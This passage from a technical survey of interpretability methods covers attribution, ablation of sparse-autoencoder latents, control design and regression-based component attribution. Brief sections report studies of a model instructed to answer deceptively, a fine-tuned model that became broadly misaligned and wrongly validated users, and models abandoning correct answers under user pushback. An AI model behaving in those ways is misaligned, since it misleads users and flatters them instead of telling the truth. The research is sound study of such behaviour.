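The last term is the edit-gradient covariance. An ablation removes more on some prompts than on others, and the model may be more or less sensitive on the prompts where more is removed. Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 on one prompt, where the slope is 0, and an activation of 0 on another, where the slope is 1. Multiplying the average removal (2) by the average slope (0.5) predicts a drop of 1. But the first-order change is zero on both prompts, because the first has no slope and the second has nothing to remove. This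 term is zero when steering by a fixed amount.

In the ablation tests, the Stein residual and the omitted-variable term together made up 89 to 98 percent of the three terms' combined size. The covariance matters more for the ablation's own predicted effect. Under zero ablation, it was larger than the product of the averages for 17 to 52 percent of latents, depending on the model.

### Latents that are silent where the probe looks

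In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the latents that FDFI selected had a noticeable predicted ablation effect, while the probe implied little or no effect. In 213 of the 217 such cases across all four models, the latent was never active at the last position. For example, a latent might be active on "Turkey" but not on "speak". Removing it changes the vector at "Turkey", and later attention heads can carry that change to the end of the sentence. The probe uses only the last position, where the ablation changes nothing directly, so it predicts zero.

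Fitting the probe to the average over the whole prompt reduced the share of latents whose ablation it couldn't detect to 2 percent or less. But these probes typically implied changes several times larger than the gradient did, and the signs still differed in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

Guo and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose a researcher has the internal vectors x₁ and x₂ and the outputs for two prompts, and w is a direction at right angles to x₁ − x₂. A second model that adds t · w·(x − x₁) to the first model's output, where x is the internal vector, gives the same outputs on both prompts for any value of t. So no statistic computed from those vectors and outputs can distinguish the two models, even though moving the vector along w has a different effect in each when t is not zero.

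Adding prompts narrows the possibilities only in directions where their vectors differ. Guo and colleagues had at most eleven prompts in each comparison group, and the vectors have up to 4,096 dimensions at each position. In the median case, over 99.9 percent of a steering edit lay outside the directions the prompts covered. The gradient avoids this limit because it is computed from the model itself rather than from a record of its behavior.

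### Choosing latents by predicted effect

Marks and colleagues helped make gradient attribution a common way to select SAE latents. They treated latents and error terms as components of the model and searched for small circuits among them. One task was to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, as in "The teacher is" and "The teachers are". They estimated the effect of giving each latent its value from the other sentence. A single gradient underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two values.

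About 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on these tasks, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits of neurons needed roughly 1,500 components in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half. The comparison favors the latents because one error term is a whole vector that can carry much more information than a neuron, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

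In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation times gradient predicts the effect of removing a latent better than activation alone. They took reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly and set selected latents to zero. Removing the latent with the highest average activation left 95 percent of the answers exactly right, compared with 80 percent when they chose the latent by activation times gradient. With ten latents, the figures were 92 and 51 percent. The edited runs used the SAE's reconstruction without its error term, but that can't explain the losses, because every answer stayed right when they removed only the lowest-scoring latent.

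Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true, in a model instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how steeply the margin between "True" and "False" changed with each latent. The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 latents in common. Removing 54 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 27 percent of the answers. Removing 54 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, but it changed the probe's own output. Removing 54 random latents flipped 1 percent. A later section covers what such control sets need to match.

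The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half, with 12 percent of answers flipped compared with 8.5 percent. Part of the difference also arose because the probe ranking ignored activations, so it could favor barely active latents, which leave little to remove. When the ranking took activation into account, the chosen latents flipped 17.6 percent of answers instead of 6.1 percent. Association can therefore be more useful than the headline comparison suggests, if the score reflects how much an ablation would remove.

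OpenAI researchers used the same approach to look for the causes of harmful answers. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each pairing a misaligned answer with an acceptable one to the same prompt. For each latent, they estimated how much mean ablation would lower the probability of the misaligned answer compared with the acceptable one. They then steered with the top 100 latents and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of these latents changed the rate of misalignment than of the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

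One latent ranked first in this search and in a separate one for the causes of answers that wrongly validate a user's beliefs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because it is most active on heated political argument. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. These increases show that the latent can produce the behavior, but not how much of the original misalignment depended on it. Measuring that would require removing the latent from the misaligned model without pushing it below its normal range.

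Attribution also suggests that larger dictionaries contain many latents with little effect. Sarkar and Deka compared SAEs with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The number of latents that were ever appreciably active grew 15.6-fold, while the number above a fixed attribution threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. But a wider SAE may split one influential latent into several that each fall below the threshold. With a threshold ten times lower, the number above it grew 21-fold, so the result depends on the threshold chosen.

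### The same latent in different contexts

A latent's direction never changes, so removing the latent always moves x along the same line. Hoang and colleagues tested whether the logits also change in a consistent way. They used three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents each, removed each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and compared the resulting logit changes across the whole vocabulary.

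Of 10,632 latents that were involved in recalling a city's country and had enough data, only 25 changed the logits in roughly the same direction every time. Of 239 latents linked to tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, only 3 did. These counts are low partly because the criteria were strict. More than half of the latents in each group didn't fit any of the patterns the researchers defined. Depending on the SAE, 14 to 36 percent of the country latents had effects that varied within a few shared directions.

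A latent can be important even if removing it has inconsistent effects. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt attached to certain words. Removing nine latents together lowered its accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine others with similar activations left it at 94 percent on average. A latent that helps copy a word should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects can vary between prompts even if its role stays the same.

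This also limits how well a prediction for one prompt applies to another. Removing latent 99439 raised the log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.201 standard deviations. In the prompt about Italy, the edit was only a quarter smaller, but it raised the log-probability of "Italian" by just 0.017 standard deviations. When Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's gradient with the average gradient from similar prompts, the prediction error doubled in GPT-2, nearly quadrupled in Llama-3.1-8B, and rose by 11 to 19 percent in the Gemma models.

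## Latents that match their labels, and the controls an ablation needs

Researchers often label a latent because its direction closely matches one they already associate with a concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such latents also have the effects their labels imply. Bal used a toy network whose true features were known in advance, unlike those of a language model.

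The network compresses 32 input numbers, called features, into a vector of 8 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from that vector. Some features counted more than others in training, and the network learned to represent 22 and drop the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-number vectors. In this type of SAE, only the k latents that respond most strongly can be active at once. The better SAE had k = 4 and the weaker one k = 13.

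For each of the 22 features, Bal picked the latent whose direction matched best and ablated it on inputs that contained only that feature. The result is the latent's ablation specificity:

specificity = average drop in the feature's own output / average absolute change in the other outputs

If the feature's output falls by 0.5 and the others change by an average of 0.005, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation affects the feature about as much as it affects the other outputs on average. A high specificity doesn't guarantee a large effect, since a drop of 0.001 also gives a specificity of 100 if the other outputs change by an average of 0.00001.

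The median specificity was 169 in the better SAE and zero in the weaker one. Of the weaker SAE's 22 matched latents, 17 had no effect because they were not active on any of 500 inputs containing the feature. Bal calls such latents causally inert.

Only one of the 17 inert latents passed a standard test of direction, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although Bal describes the 17 in the abstract as 77 percent of the features that passed. The other 16 were poorer matches to begin with. When Bal retrained the weaker SAE, 18 features passed the test and only 3 of their latents were inert. The better SAE provides more convincing evidence that direction isn't enough, because in both runs 2 of its 22 latents were inert despite cosine similarities above 0.999.

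### How a latent can point the right way and stay inactive

An SAE uses one set of weights to compute how active each latent is and another to determine what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Comparing directions tests only the second set. Bal attributes most of the inert latents in the weaker SAE to competition from other latents, which responded more strongly to the feature, so the matched latent never ranked among the top 13.

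The two inert latents in the better SAE were inert for a different reason. The toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line. Suppose feature A moves the vector to +0.6 on this line and feature B moves it to −0.6. A latent that points in the positive direction has an activation of 0.6 for A but zero for B, because activations can't be negative. Bal's matching ignores sign, so the latent matches both features perfectly, but ablating it affects only A. In the trained SAE, one latent had a specificity of 535 for one feature and zero for its opposite. Bal tested only the closest latent for each feature, so another of the 128 may well represent the opposite one.

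When Bal forced the same latent to a negative value, the opposite feature's output rose, with a specificity of 310. Steering along a direction can therefore work even if the latent with that direction does not help represent the feature.

Checking how often a latent is active when the concept is present takes far less work than an ablation, and would have caught all of these cases. Bal also ran the audit on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, and estimated each concept's direction from prompts with and without it. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to that direction, and one of those latents was inert. Seven latents are too few to show how common the problem is in language models. The median specificity of the seven was only 1.6, so a typical ablation affected its own concept little more than the others.

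### Random dictionaries that pass a causal test

The opposite problem is an intervention that works although the dictionary may not have found the model's own units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this with a causal editing task called RAVEL. Given a sentence about Paris, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. The procedure is as follows:

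1. Use the SAE to compute the latents for "Paris" and for "Tokyo".
2. Train a mask that selects which latents of "Paris" should take their values from "Tokyo".
3. Turn the edited latents back into a vector, insert it into the model, and let the model complete the sentence.

The score is the average of two parts: how often the intended attribute changes, and how often the other attributes stay the same.

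The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that restrict what training can change. The first fixes every latent's direction at a random value, and the second fixes the weights that determine when latents are active. The third lets directions change but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher. The table shows the results for one type of SAE, with the better score given where the researchers tried two kinds of random start.

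| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Directions near random start | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Activation weights fixed at random | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails the first part completely and passes the second. In the last two columns, the fully trained SAEs barely beat that score, so only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is useful for comparing them with the baselines. There, the SAE with nearly random directions did as well as the trained one, while the two baselines with completely fixed parts did worse.

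The best objection to the headline result is that training can still change a "nearly random" direction a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third baseline could therefore have learned much of what an ordinary SAE learns. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which limits similarity to such a target to about 0.31, the score fell only to 0.68.

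Their own statistics also favor trained SAEs. Across two SAE types, three layers and five baseline variants, the trained SAE did significantly better at editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. The other ten don't establish that the trained SAE and the baseline were equally good, because each variant had only three training runs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

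Even so, a successful edit shows only that a set of latents has a real effect on the model together, which is weak evidence that each latent is a real unit of the model. Suppose a model stores a city's country in the first coordinate of a vector and its language in the second. One latent points along (0.8, 0.6) and another along (0.8, −0.6). Raising both activations by 1 changes the vector by (1.6, 0), which alters the country and leaves the language alone. But each latent mixes country and language, so ablating either one by itself would change both. Training a mask can select such combinations from the 73,728 latents of these SAEs.

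Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right units either. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained four types of SAE on the vectors. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

### Latents for a single word

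A latent's label is relatively easy to check when the latent stands for one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents in six language models for ones that respond mainly to one token and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN".

They chose the latents to ablate by direction instead of activation, taking those whose direction matched one token's input vector much better than any other token's. They subtracted each latent wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they ablated other latents from the same SAE that had a similar average strength when active.

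The tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of a model and a family of SAEs. In 178 layers, ablating the single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. "Recovery" in the table is a separate measure.

| Model and SAE family | Significant layers | Median drop in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
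| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 0.003 | 96% |

The effects are consistent but mostly tiny. In six of the seven combinations, the median drop was below 0.03 logits. Some kinds of token depend on their latents more than others. 58 percent of latents for numbers changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13 percent of latents for ordinary nouns.

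The selection method also makes a drop more likely, because a latent that points toward a token will often raise that token's logit directly. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing single-token latents with the other latents that pointed most closely toward the same token. The single-token latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the drop averaged 1.91 logits for the single-token latents and 1.32 for these stricter controls, so much of the effect there may come from direction alone.

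Choosing latents by direction also means that the ablation tests the word a latent promotes, which may differ from the word it detects. For example, one GemmaScope latent chosen for "al" has the published description "the word et", which comes before "al" in citations. Removing this latent lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK latent for "al" from the same layer of the same model lowered that logit by 2.72. An ablation effect measured with one SAE may therefore not apply to another, even for the same word.

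### What recovery of a token's rank means

To measure recovery, Cho and colleagues apply the unembedding directly to the stream at the layer where they removed the latent and rank all tokens by the resulting scores. A token that ranked 10th before the ablation counts as recovered if it ranks 20th or better afterward.

High recovery means that the rest of the vector still promotes the token, through other latents or the error term. It can't reflect later layers compensating for the ablation, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do, because the researchers read the rank before any later layer runs. A token can also keep its rank despite a large drop in its score. If the score falls from 15 to 11 and the runner-up has 10, the token stays first. This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B has both the largest median drop in the final logit and the highest recovery.

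Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope latents are locally redundant and that models depend more on individual GemmaScope and BatchTopK latents. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other two families only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. A fairer comparison used 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK latents, matched by word and layer within the same Gemma model. Recovery was nearly equal, at 66 and 68 percent. Removing the BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers almost twice as much, so the SAE family does matter for some effects.

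### When one concept spreads over several latents

A latent with an accurate label may still be inactive on some examples of its concept. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on most words beginning with S. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word, and a latent for "short" is active instead.

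The researchers first trained a linear probe to identify words that start with S. The "short" latent's direction matched the probe's only a fifth as well as the S latent's did, but it activated on "short" about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does, so it added a similar amount of information about the first letter. Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S over other letters. This effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it.

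Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the pressure on SAEs to use few latents. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE could represent it with two latents, one for the letter and one for the word, but a single latent that includes both is sparser and reconstructs the vector equally well. In a toy setup with four features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only with another, it merged them in the same way.

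Absorption makes a single ablation unreliable. Zeroing the S latent on "short" changes nothing because the latent is already at zero, yet the model still uses the first letter. An average over many S words will therefore understate how much the model depends on this information. Conditional co-ablation, which revealed GPT-2 small's backup heads, wouldn't help either, because removing an inactive latent can't increase the effect of removing the "short" latent. Ablating the "short" latent removes too much, because the latent, like Steerling's leaky concepts, carries more information than its label indicates.

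One solution is to search for the concept separately on each word. Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the letter latents were inactive, then estimated the ablation effect of every latent on those words. They counted a case as absorption only if one latent had a clearly larger effect than the others and its direction partly matched the probe's.

Using this measure, they found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure misses cases where several latents share the concept. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another position.

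### Matching the control latents

A large effect is hard to interpret unless we know what a comparable edit to other latents would do. Randomly chosen latents are often too weak a control because they are rarely active. In the SAE from the "Turkish" example, a random latent has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of being active at a typical token, so removing 54 of them would leave about 99 percent of tokens unchanged. Control latents need to be active on the tested inputs about as often as the latent under study.

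Controls should also match the tested latent in the size of the edit, because removing two latents that are active equally often can change the vector by very different amounts. Cho and colleagues matched their controls on average strength when active, but a control matched this way may still be inactive at the tested positions. In two of their seven combinations, the controls' median effect was zero to five decimal places, which is what inactive latents would produce.

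*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) compares a latent with control latents that were active about as often. The model estimates a neutrino's direction from light pulses recorded by detectors in Antarctic ice. The latent was labelled as identifying bright events with little noise, and the label passed tests on new data. Zeroing the latent increased the error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls. Replacing the whole internal vector with its average changed the prediction by about 56 degrees. The label is accurate, but the part of the model that predicts direction hardly uses the latent.

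A second output, unlike the first, did depend on the latent. It came from another small network, which the researchers trained on the same internal vector to predict the size of the direction error.

A large effect can also be a sign of general damage. Another latent in the neutrino model tends to be more active on brighter events, but it failed the tests for a brightness label. Zeroing it raised the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then scaled its activation up and down, and the error increased either way. They concluded that the latent helps keep the vector in its normal range and doesn't encode which way the neutrino was traveling.

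### Negative controls and off-target outputs

Another control is to ablate a direction that failed an earlier test. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for directions in the residual stream that predict when a model will abandon a correct answer because a user objects. Before collecting data, they required a direction to reach an AUC of 0.70 and to pass a test with shuffled labels.

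A direction in Qwen2.5-7B passed, with an AUC of 0.78. Removing it on held-out questions reduced the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 8.3. The negative control removed a direction that had failed in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The rate fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1.

The control is weaker than Aamir and Bin Adil suggest by reporting no effect. Its interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the rejected direction could have had the same effect as the accepted one. The two directions also come from different models, which may differ in how easily any ablation disturbs them. A better test would ablate a rejected direction of similar edit size in Qwen2.5-7B itself.

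Measuring other outputs shows how narrow an effect is. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes ablating a single French latent in Gemma 3. The model largely stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test stayed intact. With only the model's generated text to go on, a researcher might have concluded that it no longer knew French.

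### Separating selection from testing

The latent with the largest effect in a search probably owes some of that effect to chance, so a fair test needs new inputs, such as the held-out statements that Tiwari and colleagues used. The neutrino study divided a million simulated events into five sets: 75 percent for training the SAE, 10 percent for checking its reconstructions, 7 percent for finding candidate latents, 6 percent for testing their labels and 2 percent for ablations. The researchers also fixed their thresholds before the evaluation and repeated the analysis with four separately trained SAEs. Each SAE's version of the bright-event latent had little effect on the predicted direction.

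Testing many latents at once produces false positives, even on new inputs. If none of an SAE's 1,024 latents had any effect, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 51 of them. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a test based on paired ablations that limits the expected share of false positives among the latents it accepts. This guarantee holds even when the results for different latents depend on one another, as they often will when the latents overlap. The test also lets researchers stop collecting data at any point, so they can drop a clearly inert latent early and use more runs for uncertain ones.

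## Image classifiers: fitting a linear model to many random ablations

The experiments so far removed either one component at a time or a group the researcher chose. Another approach removes hundreds of components at random, repeats this many thousands of times, and calculates how much each component mattered on average. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents such a method, COAR (component attribution via regression), developed mainly for image classifiers. COAR produces a linear decomposition whose terms come from ablations instead of from a run of the intact model.

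### From random ablations to weights

For a single image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a random subset that contains a fixed share of the model's components, such as 5 percent.
2. Set the weights of those components to zero, run the model on the image, and record the output.
3. Repeat this with tens of thousands of other random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which components were present.

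The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if component j was present in run i and 0 if it was ablated, and let yᵢ be the output of that run. The fit chooses a constant b and one weight wⱼ per component to minimize

Σ (b + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₙxᵢₙ − yᵢ)², summed over all runs i

The weight wⱼ is the predicted drop in output from ablating component j, and the predicted drop for a set of components is the sum of their weights. To test the fit, Shah and colleagues ablated new random subsets and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured outputs.

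### Predicting unseen ablations

The two ResNets are standard image classifiers. Each of their components was a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect a pattern. In the language models, each component was a single row of weights or a block of ten rows. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain labeled photographs, TinyStories contains short synthetic stories, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

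| Model and data | Components | Share ablated | Runs per example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, TinyStories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, BoolQ | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four baselines on the two ResNets and a vision transformer with 82,944 components, and COAR predicted best on all three. For ResNet-50, the best baseline added up the effects of ablating each filter alone, and its correlation was only 0.34. The model is therefore far from additive, and a filter's effect changes considerably when about 1,136 others are also removed. This may be partly due to the readout, because the strongest competing class can change from one ablation to the next.

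COAR's own correlations also allow for interactions between components. A correlation of 0.74 means the fit leaves about 45 percent of the variance unexplained. Repeating a zero ablation gives the same output, and the ResNet-18 fit had about 22 runs for each weight, so most of the unexplained variance in that fit probably comes from interactions rather than noise. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted drops are the right size, since doubling them all would leave it unchanged.

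The linear model fits less well when the share of components ablated differs from the share used to train it. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when Shah and colleagues ablated 12.5 percent of the filters and to 0.68 at 15 percent.

### Making a classifier forget a class

Shah and colleagues used the weights to lower ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "chain-link fence". They calculated weights for 10 images of these fences and 50 random images. They scored each filter by subtracting its average weight on the random images from its average weight on the fence images, then dividing the difference by its standard error. Ablating the eight filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent, while overall accuracy and accuracy on the other classes changed little.

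The weights therefore identified filters that matter much more to this class than to others. But the edit removed only eight filters, while each run used for the fit removed 1,136, so the edited model is much closer to the intact one. Choosing filters by their single-ablation effects might have worked as well here. Removing eight filters chosen that way and comparing the results would show whether the regression was necessary.

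### What a fitted weight measures

The earlier three-component example shows how a fitted weight differs from a single ablation. Keep B in place, and let a and c be 1 when A and C are present and 0 when they are ablated. The output is

1 + 3a + 2c − 2ac

This reproduces the outputs in the earlier table. Suppose that A and C are each present with probability q, independently of each other. Removing A lowers the output by 1 if C is present and by 3 if C is absent. A's fitted weight is the average of these two effects:

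q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Removing C lowers the output by 0 if A is present and by 2 if A is absent, so C's weight is 2 − 2q. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves the general result that, when components are present independently, the best linear fit gives each one a weight equal to its average effect across all combinations of the others. COAR removes a fixed number of components instead of deciding separately whether to remove each one, but with thousands of components this makes little difference.

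The table shows the weights for several values of q, along with the correlation between the fitted and true outputs. The last column is the drop that the fit predicts when both components are removed; the true drop is 3.

| Chance present (q) | Weight of A | Weight of C | Correlation | Predicted drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limit) | 1 | 0 | | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
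| 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 3 |

As q approaches 1, the weights approach the single-ablation effects, 1 and 0. At lower values of q, the weights measure how much a component matters when part of the model is already missing. No value of q gives the contributions in the intact run, which are 3 for A and 0 for C.

Random ablation can distinguish the dormant backup C from a component that always writes zero, which single ablation cannot do. C's weight is positive whenever q is below 1, while the weight of a component that always writes zero is 0 at every q.

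### Shapley values

At q = 0.5, the weights of 2 and 1 are also the Shapley values of A and C. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, imagine adding the components one at a time, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average amount by which the output rises when it joins:

φⱼ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders

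Here v is the output with only the listed components present, and P is the set of components added before j. With B already in place, A raises the output by 3 if it is added before C and by 1 if it is added after, for an average of 2. C raises the output by 2 if it is added before A and by 0 if it is added after, for an average of 1. Shapley values add up to the total gain from adding all the components, in this case the rise from 1 to 4.

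Marichal and Mathonet also explain the match. If every component has the same probability q of being present, a component's Shapley value is the average of its fitted weight over all values of q from 0 to 1. When components interact only in pairs, the weight changes linearly with q, so its average equals its value at the midpoint, q = 0.5.

When three components interact, the regression weights no longer match the Shapley values. Suppose the output is 1 when all three components are present and 0 otherwise. Each component then matters only if the other two are present, so its weight is q², where q is the probability of keeping each component. This is 1/4 at q = 0.5, but its average over all q is 1/3, which is the Shapley value. A regression on random halves of a model therefore gives Shapley values only in special cases.

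### When a good fit hides an interaction

A good fit shows that adding up the weights predicts the outputs of most random subsets of that size, but not that the components work independently. At q = 0.95, the toy fit has a correlation of 0.93, yet it predicts a drop of 1.2 for removing both A and C, less than half the true drop. This error barely affects the correlation because only 1 run in 400 removes both.

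Removing a smaller share of the components usually makes a model look more additive, because joint removals become rarer. The GPT-2 results fit this pattern. The correlation was 0.83 when Shah and colleagues ablated 5 percent of the components and 0.89 when they ablated 1 percent. Rare combinations can still be important, however. If each head in GPT-2 small had a 5 percent chance of removal, all three name movers would be missing in only 1 run in 8,000, whereas Gong and colleagues remove all three whenever they look for backups.

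More complex models can estimate interactions directly. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) randomly zeroed attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time, and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. They fitted decision trees to the results, extracted interaction terms from the trees, and used these terms to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models were more accurate than those pruned using a linear fit.

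Interactions also explained more of the variance in later layers, especially those between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer can't receive one another's output, so their interactions must arise in later components or in the accuracy score.

A linear fit may still be enough to find a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for those that matter most on math problems, using 300 evaluations of the ablated model. Ablating the top five reduced accuracy about as much as ablating five heads found by ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage, because it searched only 96 heads with a tenth of its original budget. But the result shows that a linear search can work with few evaluations when only a few heads matter.

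### The cost in model runs

COAR needs many more runs because it estimates a weight for every component and repeats the process for every example. At 100,000 runs per image, the 60 images in the chain-link fence experiment would take 6 million runs. Ablating each ResNet-50 filter separately takes 22,720 runs per image. Even with 20,000 runs, COAR predicted the effects of joint ablations better than those separate effects did, so it can be the better choice when the number of runs is similar.

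Including interactions takes even more computation. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) criticize methods such as COAR for assuming additive effects, and fit a small nonlinear network instead. They studied transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider, and changed the input particles rather than the model's components. Each jet had at most 32 particles, but they used 50,000 runs per jet to fit the network. For an ordinary transformer with eight blocks, the fit explained a median of 85 to 88 percent of the variance, depending on the type of jet.

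### Components the model could do without

A component can have a nonzero Shapley value even if the intact model doesn't need it. C has a Shapley value of 1, although removing it alone changes nothing. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) proposes scoring a component by the smallest amount it adds in any order, instead of the average. A adds at least 1 in every order, while C adds 0 when it joins after A, so only C counts as redundant.

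Their main example is a chain of three variables, each a noisy copy of the one before, with an outcome that depends only on the third. Once the third variable is known, the other two don't help predict the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, so all three get credit. The smallest amounts the variables add are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly show that only the third is needed.

The method assumes that a component which adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. This assumption fails when components only have an effect together. If the output is 1 only when A and C are both present, A adds nothing while C is missing, so MinShap classifies A as redundant, even though removing it from the intact model would lower the output from 1 to 0. Induction heads depend on an earlier head in a similar way.

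When the assumption holds, Zheng and Raskutti prove that the smallest amount a component adds is zero exactly when it adds nothing to all the others combined. In a neural network, researchers can test this directly by measuring the effect of ablating only that component. The minimum is more useful in ordinary statistics, where researchers must estimate each variable's effect from limited data. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, MinShap selected the same chemical measurements in all five rounds of cross-validation. A method that leaves out one measurement at a time was less consistent, although the two methods had nearly equal prediction errors.

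Zheng and Raskutti suggest using MinShap on SAE latents and circuits, but their experiments cover only statistical datasets. Duplicate latents would be a problem. If either of two latents is enough to produce an output, each adds nothing once the other is present, so both count as redundant under MinShap, even though removing both would destroy the output.

### Replacing several layers at once

Latents in different layers can duplicate one another because the residual stream carries information forward. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, studied the consequences by replacing the stream vectors at several layers with SAE reconstructions. If Δ(S) is the rise in the language model's loss after replacement at every layer in the set S, they define overinteraction as

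OI(S) = Δ(S) − Σ Δ({ℓ}), summed over the layers ℓ in S

This quantity extends the pairwise interaction to any number of layers, and it is zero if the losses add. For four layers of Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs gave large negative values, meaning that replacing all four layers together did much less damage than the sum of the losses from replacing each one separately. One possible reason is that the reconstructions lose some of the same information at each layer, so adding the separate losses counts that loss several times.

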